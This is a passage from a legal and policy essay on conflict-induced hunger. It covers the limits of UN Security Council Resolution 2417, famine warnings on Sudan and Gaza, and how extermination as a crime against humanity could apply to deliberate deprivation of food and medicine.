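| 10 | Strongly urges states to investigate starvation within their jurisdiction and, where appropriate, act against those responsible | Exhortation |
| 11–13 | Asks the Secretary-General to cover hunger in country reports, to warn of famine risk swiftly, and to brief the Council every year | A task for UN officials |

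Article 25 of the UN Charter requires member states to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council normally uses "decides" or "demands" when it intends to bind states, and often invokes Chapter VII of the Charter, which deals with threats to peace. None of the resolution's thirteen paragraphs contains such language. A government that never investigates its own generals therefore does not breach paragraph 10, although it may well be breaching the Geneva Conventions. Likewise, the rules in paragraph 1 bind warring parties through treaties and customary law, independently of the resolution.

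The Secretary-General, by contrast, has a duty under the Charter to perform the tasks the Council gives him. Emanuela-Chiara Gillard (2021), in *Conflict-Induced Hunger and the Security Council*, notes that better reporting is the only specific follow-up the resolution requires.

Resolution 2417 did not create a crime, so no prosecutor can charge anyone with violating it. Its preamble states that starving civilians as a method of warfare "may constitute a war crime", which does not change the definition of that crime or settle the dispute about intent.

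The resolution's additions were political and procedural. In paragraph 4, the members accepted that unlawfully denying aid may amount to a threat to international peace and security. The Charter uses almost the same words for the condition that allows the Council to impose measures on a state without its consent. A government that blocks food convoys can still call this an internal affair, but it has to argue against a text that all fifteen members supported.

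In paragraph 12, the Council asked the Secretary-General to report "swiftly" when a risk of conflict-induced famine and widespread food insecurity arises. He can do so before an area crosses the IPC's famine thresholds. The Council said it would give these reports its "full attention" but did not commit to a meeting or a deadline.

### The warning notes

The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, writes these warnings, at first under the name of white papers and later as white notes. They go to every Council member but not to the public. Gillard describes the first four, and Security Council Report's *November 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), from an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, describes how members received some of them:

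- **South Sudan, July 2018.** The Council held closed consultations in August and called publicly for unhindered access. UN experts briefed it again in November.
- **Yemen, October 2018.** OCHA asked for a ceasefire around ports and other infrastructure, an end to import restrictions and more foreign currency for the central bank. Individual states could do much of this without the Council.
- **Yemen, South Sudan, north-eastern Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, September 2020.** OCHA put four crises into a single note.
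- **Tigray, May 2021.** The Council's African members objected to a formal meeting.
- **Burkina Faso, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Haiti, 2023.** African members objected again, because Burkina Faso was not on the Council's agenda. The Council held an informal dialogue instead.

A note on Sudan followed in March 2024, and white notes also prompted several of the later meetings on Sudan and Gaza.

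Gillard offers some reasons why OCHA sent so few notes in the early years. OCHA is responsible for the notes, but the World Food Programme (WFP) and the Food and Agriculture Organization have most of the data and get no credit for the work. OCHA and the WFP also fear that they will lose access if a report is harsh. In 2021 China, India and Russia opposed a proposal for two reports a year. The United States and the Netherlands then asked OCHA for two notes a year, according to Global Rights Compliance's *Protection of civilians four years on* (2022). In August 2026 Security Council Report still listed a regular cycle as a future option.

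The rest of the reporting has also been limited. Gillard found that the first two annual reports on protecting civilians gave conflict-induced hunger two paragraphs in sixteen pages. It also appeared to her that UN officials weren't supplying the information on hunger that paragraph 11 requests for country reports.

The Council has sometimes used the sanctions power mentioned in paragraph 9. Its Somalia sanctions committee listed the armed group al-Shabaab in 2010, partly for obstructing aid. In July 2019 its Mali committee listed Ahmed Ag Albachar, who headed a humanitarian commission in the northern region of Kidal, also for obstructing aid. Both listings relied on criteria in country-specific resolutions that predate Resolution 2417. The Mali sanctions lapsed in 2023 after a Russian veto. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes accountability for starvation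 as an underused tool, particularly in Gaza and Sudan.

In April 2021 the Council unanimously adopted a second general text, Resolution 2573, on objects indispensable to civilian survival. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Strongly Condemns Attacks against Critical Civilian Infrastructure* (2021), members condemned attacks that deprive civilians of such objects and demanded that all parties comply with the laws of war. The draft's preamble (UN Security Council, 2021) also refers to the operation, maintenance and repair of infrastructure that delivers essential services. This is useful because towns that depend on pumps and power lines also depend on the engineers who keep them running. But Resolution 2573 created no sanctions or new crime, and at the meeting the British representative complained that members had the means to act on starvation and had not done so.

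### Sudan

The white note of March 2024 is the best test of the warning channel, because it reached the Council about five months before analysts confirmed a famine in Sudan. A UN official recalled in the UN Security Council's *Protection of civilians in armed conflict* (2025) that the note had warned of millions of people slipping into catastrophic food insecurity. The Council met that March to discuss hunger in Sudan. In June 2024 it adopted Resolution 2736, which demanded that the Rapid Support Forces end their siege of El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, but they continued the siege.

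In August 2024 the IPC confirmed famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people near El Fasher. It later found famine in two more camps and in the Western Nuba Mountains in South Kordofan. In November Russia vetoed a draft resolution calling for an end to the fighting and better protection for civilians. The other fourteen Council members supported it.

The Rapid Support Forces captured El Fasher on 26 October 2025 and massacred civilians there. TRT World's *UN* (2025) reported that about a week later the IPC found famine in both El Fasher and Kadugli, a besieged town in South Kordofan. Conditions in Dilling, another besieged town, seemed similar, but the analysts had too little data to classify it. Across Sudan, 21.2 million people faced acute food insecurity, 375,000 of them in phase 5.

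Many people from El Fasher fled towards Chad. In December, surveyors found acute malnutrition in 52.9% of children in Um Baru, an area on the route. UN News described this rate as nearly twice the famine threshold. The Council held closed consultations on 9 February 2026. In a press statement, its members expressed grave concern about conflict-induced famine and demanded access for aid.

In May 2026 the IPC did not reconfirm the famine in North Darfur, but it considered 14 areas at risk of famine and estimated that 135,000 people were in catastrophic conditions. Nearly 19.5 million people, two in every five Sudanese, still faced acute food insecurity. By October a severe El Niño drought had hit more than half of the country, and the IPC reported crop failures, rising cereal prices and a sharp increase in severely malnourished patients in North and South Darfur. A defendant could blame the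 drought for the hunger, but it can't explain the famine that analysts confirmed two years earlier in a camp near a besieged city.

### Gaza

The Council met on food insecurity in Gaza in February 2024, November 2024 and June 2025. In August 2025 the IPC confirmed a famine in Gaza governorate, which includes Gaza City, and expected it to spread south to Deir al-Balah and Khan Younis by the end of September. Israel called the finding a lie. In the Council, the United States also disputed it and blamed Hamas for diverting aid. In September the United States vetoed a draft resolution, supported by all the other members, that demanded a ceasefire and an end to Israel's restrictions on aid.

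Negotiations outside the Council produced a ceasefire in October 2025. *Hunger and malnutrition stalk Gazans, a year on from ceasefire* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that enough food had entered by December for the UN to lift the famine declaration. According to *Food insecurity has improved in Gaza, but the gains are fragile* (Arab News, 2026), the IPC attributed the later improvement to less fighting and Israel's decision to let in more aid. This is strong evidence that access was a large part of the problem, although a ceasefire also changes much else.

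The improvement has not lasted well. The IPC counted just over 1.2 million people in phase 3 or worse between mid-April and June 2026 and expected 1.4 million between July and December, including 212,000 in phase 4. COGAT, the Israeli defence ministry's body for civilian affairs in the Palestinian territories, told reporters in October that the situation was stable. In November the World Food Programme (WFP) was $436 million short for the next six months and was serving hot meals only every second day, according to ABC Color's *La falta de fondos y el invierno amenazan con agravar la crisis* (2026). If aid stops, up to 1.9 million people, 90% of the population, could be acutely food insecure by the end of the year. The WFP's *Winter Hits Gaza Hard as Food and Shelter Aid Runs Short* (2026) lists continued restrictions on access as a cause, along with the lack of money.

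### Has the resolution made a difference?

The case for the resolution is that governments can no longer plausibly claim ignorance. The Council now debates hunger regularly, and two members act as focal points who arrange meetings when a warning arrives. In 2026 the focal points, Denmark and Bahrain, began holding monthly expert meetings on the worst crises. Gillard saw the clearest progress in criminal law, where ICC member states extended the starvation crime to civil wars in 2019, but they acted outside the Council, so the resolution can at most have helped.

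Warnings can also be evidence of knowledge, as they were in the Gaza warrants. A white note is less useful as evidence because it is confidential, so a general can say he never saw it. Gillard sees no clear reason for the secrecy, given that OCHA's recommendations often concern states outside the Council. Publishing the notes would make them better evidence, although it could increase the risk to aid agencies' access.

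Action Against Hunger's *What can we do to implement UNSCR 2417* (2025) concludes that the resolution has not significantly influenced the conduct of hostilities. At a Council debate on 25 August 2026, the charity's co-head, Perrine Benoist, cited more than 9,300 incidents in which conflict-related violence had affected food systems, including over 3,200 bombings of markets, farmland and water systems. IPS's *Consequences of Inaction* (2026) reports that Carl Skau, the acting head of the WFP, said at the same debate that everyone had seen the atrocities in El Fasher coming and that the Council had failed to act.

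Speakers compared Sudan with Somalia, where early action with the Council's support helped avert famine in 2017 and 2022. The 2017 success predates the resolution, however, so its warning channel can't have been essential.

The critics are right about enforcement. In Sudan, the members had a warning, met on it and issued a specific demand, but the siege went on for sixteen more months. In Gaza, earlier demands for aid had not prevented a famine, and a veto blocked a new demand after analysts confirmed the famine. More frequent notes would not have solved either problem. Some permanent members also doubt that the Council should do this work. Russia prefers to leave hunger in general to other UN bodies, and said in the August debate that the resolution needs no "expanded interpretation or new mechanisms". China is wary of the Council taking on subjects that China thinks belong elsewhere, especially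 climate change.

### How much of the world's hunger falls outside it

UN agencies, the European Union and other partners publish the standard count of people in acute food insecurity each year in the *Global Report on Food Crises*. The count was 105.2 million in 2016 and more than 294 million in 2024. *Two-thirds of global hunger concentrated in 10 conflict-hit countries* (Mishra, 2026) reports that the 2026 edition gives a figure of 266 million in 47 countries for 2025.

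The apparent improvement mostly reflects missing data. World Food Program USA's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen* (2026) reports that 18 countries and territories had no comparable figures for 2025. Three of them, Burkina Faso, the Republic of Congo and Ethiopia, had accounted for more than 27 million people in 2024. Wider coverage may also explain part of the rise since 2016. The number of people in phase 5, the most extreme level of hunger, has grown much faster than the total. Food Security Cluster's *The 2026 Global Report on Food Crises* (2026) puts it at about 155,000 in 2016 and 1.4 million in 2025.

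When the Security Council adopted Resolution 2417, it cited 74 million people going hungry in armed conflicts. According to Al Jazeera's *Global Hunger Report Warns Of Rising Malnutrition And Famine Risks* (2026), conflict was the main cause of acute food insecurity in 19 countries, where 147.4 million people were acutely food insecure. Extreme weather was the main cause for 87.5 million people and economic shocks for 29.8 million.

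Weather and economic shocks together account for about 117 million people, or 44% of the total. This is the closest available estimate of how many hungry people live outside armed conflict, but it is rough. It may include people in countries at war where drought is the main cause of hunger, and it leaves out people in any peaceful provinces of countries where conflict is the main cause.

War can also cause hunger in countries far from the fighting. Since 28 February 2026, the war between Iran and the United States and Israel has disrupted oil and fertiliser shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. By early June, the WFP estimated that the disruption had pushed 1.3 million people in Sri Lanka into hunger. The preamble to Resolution 2417 mentions indirect effects such as higher food prices, and Denmark, in the UN Security Council's *Food Under Fire* (2026), asked members to consider effects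 far beyond the fighting. It remains unsettled whether the warning duty covers these indirect effects.

Resolution 2417 does not cover hunger unrelated to armed conflict. If a government at peace cut a province off from food, paragraph 12 would not require the Secretary-General to issue a warning, and the starvation war crime would not apply. A prosecutor would have to charge a crime that can be committed in peacetime, such as extermination.

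## Extermination by depriving people of food and medicine

Extermination is a crime against humanity that essentially means killing civilians on a large scale. It does not require an armed conflict. According to the Case Matrix Network's commentary, every legal instrument on crimes against humanity since the Second World War has listed it. The Rwanda and Yugoslavia tribunals mostly applied it to massacres, but under article 7(2)(b) of the Rome Statute it also includes slower killing through "the intentional infliction of conditions of life" that are "calculated to bring about the destruction of part of a population". The article's only example is "the deprivation of access to food and medicine".

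### The four elements

The United Kingdom copied the Elements of Crimes into its own law in *The International Criminal Court Act 2001 (Elements of Crimes) Regulations 2001* (2001). They divide extermination into four parts:

1. The perpetrator killed at least one person. He may have done so directly or indirectly, including by inflicting conditions of life calculated to destroy part of a population.
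2. The killing was a mass killing of civilians, or part of one.
3. The killing belonged to an attack on civilians, and that attack was widespread or systematic.
4. The perpetrator was aware of this connection with the attack, or intended it.

The third and fourth elements apply to every crime against humanity. The International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes* (2000) explains that the attack need not be military, but a state or organisation must have a policy of committing it.

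The first two elements amount to murder on a mass scale. The International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals (IRMCT), which took over the remaining work of the Rwanda and Yugoslavia tribunals, publishes extracts from their appeal judgments. IRMCT's *Extermination* shows that judges can't convict someone of both murder and extermination for the same deaths, because scale is the only difference between the two crimes. They can convict someone of both genocide and extermination, because each requires something the other does not.

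### Conditions of life

The article introduces food and medicine with "inter alia" ("among other things"), so they are only examples. Pairing them makes sense because hungry people mostly die of infectious diseases, and a government that closes clinics therefore makes a food shortage much deadlier. A government can also cut off both without using armed force.

For other examples, lawyers can look to genocide, since one way of committing it is to inflict conditions of life calculated to destroy a group physically. In the Case Matrix Network's commentary, the legal scholar Paul Behrens lists conditions that judges at the two tribunals have mentioned under this heading:

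- a subsistence diet
- refusal of necessary medical care
- systematic expulsion from homes
- lack of proper housing, clothing or hygiene
- excessive work.

In 2010 ICC judges took a similar view of the contamination of water pumps in Darfur, in the genocide case against Omar al-Bashir, then President of Sudan. The Case Matrix Network quotes a judgment that gives the example of extermination by introducing a deadly virus into a population and preventing medical care.

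The conditions have to threaten people's lives. The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges refused to count the destruction of religious sites among them, and the Case Matrix Network notes that showing the conditions were meant to dissolve a group isn't enough. A government's closure of every school and mosque in a province isn't extermination by itself, even if it destroys the community's way of life.

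Extermination can also consist of failing to act. In 2008 the Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges ruled on the case of Athanase Seromba, who took part in destroying a church in which Tutsi civilians died. They defined the conduct required for extermination as any act, omission or combination of the two that contributes, directly or indirectly, to the killing of a large number of people (IRMCT). Kearney (2014), in *Food Deprivations as Crimes Against Humanity*, concludes that failing to procure food or medical care can be enough. This is probably right, but "infliction" is a strong word. A governor who keeps full grain stores locked inflicts hunger much more clearly than one who fails to buy grain before a drought.

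### Part of a population

The prohibition of genocide protects only national, ethnical, racial and religious groups, whereas the victims of extermination can be any civilians and need not have anything in common. A government that starves landowners, supporters of an opposition party or everyone in a valley can therefore commit extermination without committing genocide.

The difference matters most when officials target a place. Behrens notes that someone who picks out a district for punishment may not be targeting the group that lives there "as such", which genocide requires. Crimes against humanity usually cover such a case. The Rwanda tribunal's statute was narrower because it required the attack to be on national, political, ethnic, racial or religious grounds, a requirement the Rome Statute does not impose for extermination.

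It is less clear how large the "part" must be. Trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Radislav Krstić, referred to a "numerically significant part of the population" and added that the population could itself be quite small. The answer can depend heavily on which population the judges choose, as a later case from eastern Bosnia shows. Milan Lukić was on trial for, among other things, an incident on Pionirska Street in Višegrad in which 59 people died. Most of them came from the village of Koritnik, whose Muslim area had about 20 houses and 60 residents. Measured against the village, almost everyone had died, but 59 deaths would have been a small fraction of the region's population. The appeal judges rejected the complaint that a single village was too narrow a comparison.

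### How many deaths are enough

There is no minimum number. IRMCT's *Massiveness requirement* collects the appeal judgments on scale, and the figures in them are surprisingly low:

| Case | Deaths that judges accepted as extermination |
|---|---|
| Akayesu (Rwanda tribunal) | 16 |
| Setako (Rwanda tribunal) | 30 to 40 |
| Sesay and others (Special Court for Sierra Leone) | 30 to 40 in one incident, 63 and 64 in others |
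| Lukić, Pionirska Street (Yugoslavia tribunal) | 59 |
| Lukić, Bikavac (Yugoslavia tribunal) | at least 60 |

Other convictions were for thousands of deaths. Judges consider when and where the killings happened, how the killers chose their victims, and whether they targeted a collective or particular people. They may also consider the population density of the victims' home area. None of these factors is a separate requirement. If the death toll is far above what the crime requires, judges can treat it as a reason for a heavier sentence, as they did with the roughly 2,000 Tutsi who died at Nyange Church in Rwanda.

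A defendant in a famine trial is therefore unlikely to be acquitted because too few people died. In a large city, closing one hospital could cause sixteen deaths within days, so an official's guilt depends mainly on the other elements of the crime, especially what he knew and intended.

Judges have disagreed about how many deaths each defendant must be responsible for, as two trial judgments quoted by the Case Matrix Network show. In the case of Mitar Vasiljević, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that responsibility for one killing, or a limited number, is not enough. In the case of Clément Kayishema and Obed Ruzindana, the Rwanda tribunal held that a single death is enough if the defendant knew that it was part of a mass killing. The Elements of Crimes follow the Rwanda tribunal on this point. A guard who turns one dying patient away from a clinic could therefore be guilty of extermination if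 he knows that he is taking part in a mass killing. A killing also counts if it is the first in a mass killing.

### Adding up deaths over years

Starvation deaths are usually spread over many villages and months. Whether a prosecutor may count them together depends on case law about massacres, which courts took some time to settle.

In 2011 the Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges refused to combine killings committed over two months in different prefectures, by different perpetrators and in different circumstances. But in 2014 they allowed trial judges to combine massive killings across all of Rwanda up to mid-July 1994. In the 2015 case of the Bosnian Serb general Zdravko Tolimir, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges held that the killings need not be concentrated in one place or a short period. However, they refused to add the killing of three leaders from the town of Žepa to the mass killings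 after the fall of Srebrenica.

The clearest statement on combining separate incidents came in 2016, in the appeal of Mićo Stanišić and Stojan Župljanin. According to IRMCT, the judges held that incidents count together if they belong to the same operation. Time is one factor, but there is no fixed limit, and no incident has to be large by itself. The judges noted that an earlier trial chamber had combined ten incidents over almost eight months of 1992, with about 740 deaths in all, although it did not convict the defendant of extermination.

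Eight months is still a short time for a food policy. Kearney argues that the time between deaths should be irrelevant because article 7 sets no period, and that deaths from chronic malnutrition can therefore count. By contrast, the Kayishema judges wrote that a mass killing "event" requires killings close together in time and place. This would exclude most slow famines, but the 2016 appeal judgment treats time much more flexibly.

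A single policy that one government maintains in one area should qualify as a single operation. It is a better candidate than a string of massacres by different army units, because the same decision causes all the deaths. Prosecutors would find it much harder to combine dozens of decisions that different ministers made for different reasons over twenty years. They would need evidence connecting the decisions, and the 2011 judgment suggests that judges can't establish that connection merely by adding the deaths together.

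Prosecutors do not have to identify the victims by name. In 2004 the Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges overturned a trial ruling that had required the killing of "certain named or described persons". This helps prosecutors in famine cases, where many of the dead may be recorded only as part of a total in a mortality survey.

### What "calculated" means

Extermination includes inflicting conditions of life "calculated" to destroy part of a population. "Calculated" could mean that an official must have aimed at this destruction, or only that he knew people would die in large numbers. Under the first reading, an official who starved people as a side effect of another plan could argue in his defence that he never wanted anyone to die.

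Luciano argues in *Starvation at the International Criminal Court* that destruction must be the aim, citing the legal scholars Randle DeFalco and Johan Van der Vyver, among others. In everyday English, something "calculated" to bring about a result is meant to bring it about. The definition already requires the infliction of the conditions to be "intentional", so "calculated" should add something. Article 30 applies "unless otherwise provided", and "calculated" could be such a provision. If the word is still ambiguous, article 22 requires the judges to interpret it in favour of the accused.

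Some genocide case law uses similar language. According to the Case Matrix Network, the trial judges in the case of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader, described slow methods of destruction by which the perpetrator "ultimately seeks the death" of the group's members. But genocide always requires an intention to destroy the group, so we can infer little from this about a crime without that requirement.

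Matthew Gillett, who wrote the Case Matrix Network's commentary on extermination, takes the other view. He finds no special rule on the mental element for this crime and concludes that article 30 applies, which would make oblique intent sufficient. The outline in Case Matrix Network's *Art. 7(1)(b) Crime against humanity of extermination* therefore accepts either direct or oblique intent as to the deaths, and also requires that the perpetrator was aware of the mass killing.

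But if "calculated" does not describe the perpetrator's aim, it must describe something else, and Behrens thinks that in genocide it describes the conditions. He gives the example of a commander who orders a camp guard to put the inmates on a diet too small to live on. The commander has done the calculating, and the guard only has to know what kind of diet it is. On this view, "calculated" concerns a circumstance, and article 30 requires awareness of a circumstance, not a desire for it.

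The International Criminal Court's Elements of Crimes support Behrens. For genocide by conditions of life, they require that the perpetrator intended to destroy the group and, as a separate element, that the conditions were calculated to destroy it. The second element would be largely redundant if "calculated" already meant that the perpetrator wanted the group destroyed. For extermination, the Elements use "calculated" without requiring an intention to destroy. According to their introduction, the Elements also indicate any exceptions to article 30, and they indicate none for extermination.

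In Behrens's example, somebody wanted the inmates to die, or at least designed the diet with that in mind. The argument does not cover a case where nobody wanted the deaths but everybody involved knew they would follow, because it is odd to say that anyone in that case "calculated" the conditions to kill. The best answer is that lawyers have long used "calculated to" to mean "likely to" as well, as when they call a misleading label calculated to deceive, whatever the shopkeeper intended. The Case Matrix Network's guide to proving the genocide version fits this sense. It lists the nature of the conditions, how long they lasted and the characteristics of the victims, and does not require direct evidence of a calculation.

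The tribunals' judgments don't settle the matter, because their statutes did not define extermination with the word "calculated". In 2004 the Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges held that extermination includes subjecting people to conditions "that would inevitably lead to death", if the accused intended this result. The Yugoslavia tribunal adopted the same definition in 2006. The Seromba judgment comes closest to accepting knowledge as enough. The appeal judges found the required intent in Seromba's role, his knowledge that destroying the church would inevitably kill many people, and his awareness of the wider attack on the Tutsi. They did not ask separately whether he wanted the people in the church dead. Still, a defence lawyer could reply that the judges were using his knowledge as evidence of what he wanted, and that people who destroy an occupied church usually want to kill those inside.

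### Recklessness

The tribunals sometimes required less than knowledge. According to the Guide to Humanitarian Law, an online reference work, the Kayishema judges held in 1999 that recklessness or even gross negligence was sufficient for extermination. But the Case Matrix Network notes that in 2003 the trial judges in the Milomir Stakić case at the Yugoslavia tribunal excluded negligence and gross negligence.

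In the 2016 Stanišić and Župljanin judgment, the appeal judges held that for killing on a large scale, it is enough that the accused wilfully caused serious bodily harm that he should reasonably have known might lead to death, provided he intended to do so on a large scale. They mentioned subjecting people to deadly living conditions as a separate form of extermination, and did not lower the standard for it.

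In work published in February 2014, Kearney saw a recklessness standard emerging in international criminal law. Ten months later, the ICC Appeals Chamber ruled against such a standard in Lubanga.

The better reading for the ICC is that knowledge is enough. This fits the structure of the Elements, and "calculated" still excludes conditions that make life worse without being deadly. But the argument from article 22 is serious, and a cautious prosecutor would also look for evidence of aim. Luciano's own examples show how hard it is to insist on aim. Luciano concludes that Soviet leaders could be convicted of extermination for the famine of 1946–1947, but also says that they did not mean to cause the deaths and only knew that deaths were almost certain to follow. That is oblique intent, which should be insufficient if destruction must be the aim.

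### Deprivation cases at the ICC

ICC judges have had few occasions to decide the question. In the al-Bashir case, the prosecutor alleged that the systematic destruction of the means of survival in Darfur was a form of extermination. In March 2009, the judges found reasonable grounds to believe that extermination had taken place, but they relied on acts such as the killing of more than a thousand civilians in connection with an attack on a town and did not explicitly mention the destruction of food and water.

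In July 2010 ICC judges noted in passing that deadly conditions of life can amount to extermination if they are calculated to destroy "that group, in whole or in part". The judges did not explain why they were using the wording of genocide for a different crime, or what "calculated" meant. ICC judges declined to find extermination when they issued the Gaza warrants in 2024.

Successful prosecutions over food have mostly concerned prisons and camps. As of 2013, Kearney could find no case in which prosecutors had charged a government's leaders with crimes against humanity over widespread deaths from chronic malnutrition outside a prison. Causation and knowledge are easy to prove in a prison because the inmates can't buy food elsewhere and the commander can see them getting thinner.

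### A governor closes the clinics

Suppose a governor closes all the clinics and grain stores in a province of a million people, and over four years 3,000 people die who would otherwise have lived. Suppose prosecutors can also prove an attack on the civilian population and the policy behind it. The death toll is far above anything the tribunals required. Judges would probably treat the deaths as a single operation, because they all follow from one man's decision about one province.

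| What the governor wanted and knew | If destruction must be the aim | If knowledge is enough |
|---|---|---|
| He wanted fewer people in the province | Extermination | Extermination |
| He wanted obedience, and meant some residents to die as a warning to the rest | Extermination | Extermination |
| He wanted to save money, and knew that residents had no other food or care and that many would die | No | Extermination |
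| He wanted to export the grain to pay for factories that would make the whole country richer, and knew that many residents would die | No | Extermination |
| He wanted to save money, and thought that traders and charities would probably step in, but knew they might not | No | No |
| The same, but after a year he learned that nobody had stepped in and that people were dying, and he kept everything closed | No | Extermination, for the later deaths |
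| He wanted to save money, and never asked what would happen | No | No |

The governor who wants obedience is guilty on either reading because he needs the deaths to frighten everyone else. The governor who exports the grain doesn't need anyone to die, and would be glad if the residents managed without it. He is not guilty if destruction must be the aim, however certain he was of the deaths, but if knowledge is enough, he is as guilty as the governor who was saving money, because his hopes for the country are only a motive.

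The governor who learns the truth after a year is probably the most realistic example. If the deaths were spread evenly over the four years, about 2,250 of the 3,000 occurred after he knew. He had the authority to open the stores, and extermination can consist of an omission. This answers the argument his lawyers would make, that he had merely failed to reverse an old decision.

The death toll does give the defence some arguments. Three thousand deaths over four years is about two extra deaths a day, while the IPC's famine threshold for a province of this size would be 200 a day. A governor could learn of two extra deaths a day from a report, but he would not notice them while travelling through the province. His lawyers would also question whether 3,000 people, only 0.3% of the residents, are a numerically significant part of the population.

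They might also say that he couldn't have predicted any particular death. This argument is weak if the closed clinics provided dialysis. A governor whose doctors tell him that nearly all the patients will die within weeks is virtually certain of the result, even if he doesn't know who they are. The argument is better if the closures slightly raised everyone's risk of death in the province. Among a million people, a slightly higher risk makes some deaths a statistical certainty, and the wording of article 30 could cover that, but the same is true of many ordinary cuts to a health budget. The tribunals' definition can distinguish these cases because it requires conditions that would lead to people's deaths. Patients who lose dialysis live in such conditions, but a healthy adult whose nearest clinic is now an hour further away does not.

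### Survivors

Extermination requires killing, so, as Luciano notes, it does not cover people who survive a famine. Most people who go hungry in a food crisis do survive, some with lasting damage to their health. If the governor's closures also left 100,000 children malnourished, he could not be convicted of extermination for harming them. To cover their suffering, a prosecutor would have to add another charge, such as other inhumane acts.

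A prosecutor could argue that this limit comes from the Elements of Crimes and not from the Statute. The argument would probably fail, because the tribunals consistently defined extermination as killing on a large scale and the Statute requires judges to construe definitions strictly. The prosecutor could point out that the Elements only assist the judges and must be consistent with the Statute. Article 7(2)(b) of the Statute refers to inflicting conditions of life, so on a literal reading the crime might be complete as soon as the conditions exist. Genocide by conditions of life works roughly this way, because it requires no proof that any part of the group was destroyed.

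If a governor cut off food and medicine to a province, but an aid agency got both in before anyone died, he could be charged with at most attempted extermination, even if he had wanted everyone there dead. The war crime of starvation does not require that anyone die.

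## When a policy counts as an attack on a civilian population

Judges could convict a governor of crimes against humanity for closing his province's clinics and grain stores only if the closures were part of a widespread or systematic attack directed against civilians. This threshold keeps isolated murders and ordinary bad government out of international courts. Article 7 of the Rome Statute defines an attack as "a course of conduct involving the multiple commission of acts" listed in the article, under a state or organisational policy to commit such an attack. The accused must also know about the attack.

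The International Law Commission (2019), a UN body of legal experts, adopted the same definition in its draft articles on crimes against humanity. Its commentary collects the main judgments on each phrase of the definition.

### Attacks without violence

The Rwanda tribunal held in its 1998 judgment on Jean-Paul Akayesu, a mayor, that an attack may be "non violent in nature". It gave as examples a system of apartheid and pressure on the population "to act in a particular manner". The Elements of Crimes specify only that the attack need not be military.

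Under the Rome Statute, an attack on a civilian population consists of acts listed in article 7. If officials kill many people by cutting off food and medicine, under a policy of doing so, the killings themselves can be the attack, and the prosecutor doesn't also need evidence of shootings or burnt villages. In the 2014 Katanga judgment, an ICC trial chamber used narrower language than other judges have, writing that an attack may involve "any form of violence", and a defence lawyer could argue that locking a grain store isn't violence. But the acts listed in article 7 include extermination by depriving people of food and medicine.

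At the ICC, pressure on a population counts as an attack only if it takes the form of a listed act. A tax that ruins a million farmers is not an attack unless it also kills them, drives them out or subjects them to another listed act.

A national food policy will usually be both widespread and systematic, although either is enough. "Widespread" mostly refers to the number of victims. There is no minimum number, and the victims may all live in one small area. "Systematic" refers to organisation, and judges look for a pattern that is unlikely to have arisen by chance. Officials who withhold food generally do it through orders, quotas and checkpoints, so the pattern is easy to show. Nearly everyone is a civilian in peacetime. The Rwanda tribunal excluded only people who have a duty to maintain public order and may lawfully use force to do so, such as soldiers and police.

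### The population as the target

"Directed against" is a much harder condition for a prosecutor to prove. In 2001, trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held in the case of Dragoljub Kunarac, a Bosnian Serb commander, that the civilian population must be "the primary object of the attack". Incidental harm to civilians doesn't satisfy this test. ICC judges have adopted the test in several cases. The International Law Commission adds that "directed" concerns the intention of the attack, not its physical result, so a high death toll is not enough.

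In 2016 the trial judges in the Bemba case listed evidence that can show who the target was. It includes the methods used, the number and status of the victims, whether the attack discriminated between groups, and whether the attackers took the precautions that the laws of war require. (The appeal judges acquitted Bemba in 2018 on other grounds.)

The list was clearly written for battlefields, where the intended target may have been an enemy force rather than civilians. In a peacetime famine there may be no such force, so the defendant would instead say that the victims were incidental to another purpose, such as balancing the budget, exporting more grain or keeping the government in power.

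One good reply is that ICC judges, in the case of Laurent Gbagbo, the former president of Côte d'Ivoire, held that a prosecutor need not prove any particular motive behind the policy. Another is that a UN commission of inquiry concluded in 2014 that North Korean officials had committed crimes against humanity through their food policies. *Economic Sanctions, International Law, and Crimes against Humanity* (Akande, Akhavan and Bjorge, 2021) quotes the commission's finding that these policies served "the purposes of sustaining the current political system", and that the officials were fully aware they would worsen starvation. The officials apparently wanted to stay in power and accepted that people would go hungry as a result. However, the commission was not a court, and nobody has been tried on the basis of its finding.

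A reasonable way to reconcile these authorities is to ask whether the policy works by depriving people of what they need or deprives them only as a by-product. A governor who empties a province's grain stores and ships the contents abroad is taking the residents' food, and his plan can't work if they keep it. A motorway that happens to put the local grain merchants out of business would serve its purpose just as well if everyone still had enough to eat. The judgments in the Commission's commentary don't draw this distinction, and a strict judge could still acquit the governor because he wanted the grain and had no interest in the people.

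### The policy behind the attack

The Katanga judges held that a state need not announce its policy or even write it down. The policy can change as events unfold, and judges can infer it from repeated acts or preparations. Regional and local authorities can also have such a policy, so the governor's own policy would be enough even if the national government knew nothing about it.

The policy must be to commit an attack. Under the Elements of Crimes, the state or organisation must "actively promote or encourage" the attack. A footnote adds that, in exceptional circumstances, a deliberate failure to act can implement such a policy if it is "consciously aimed at encouraging such attack". Under the same footnote, a policy cannot be inferred solely from the absence of government action.

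Suppose a militia is burning crops in a valley, and the interior minister keeps the police in their barracks so that it can finish. His inaction is aimed at encouraging the attack. If he keeps them there because he fears losing them, his inaction doesn't have that aim, even though the farmers lose the same harvest. A government's slow reaction to a drought is even further from a policy of attack.

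Even if a failure to procure food can satisfy the conduct requirement for the accused, the prosecutor must also prove a policy, and a mere failure to help is not enough to prove one.

Older texts were broader. In 1954 the International Law Commission proposed to cover private individuals who acted with the "toleration" of the authorities. Customary law may not require a policy at all. The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges held in the Kunarac case in 2002 that it does not, though other lawyers have criticised that ruling.

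The accused doesn't need to have made the policy or to know much about it. The Elements of Crimes do not require knowledge of all the attack's characteristics or of the "precise details" of the plan. In the Bemba case, the trial judges considered it sufficient that a perpetrator knowingly engaged in conduct that the policy envisaged. A guard who turns back flour lorries can be guilty if he knows that the government is starving the province, even if he has never seen the order or privately wants the lorries to get through.

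### A blockade and a budget cut

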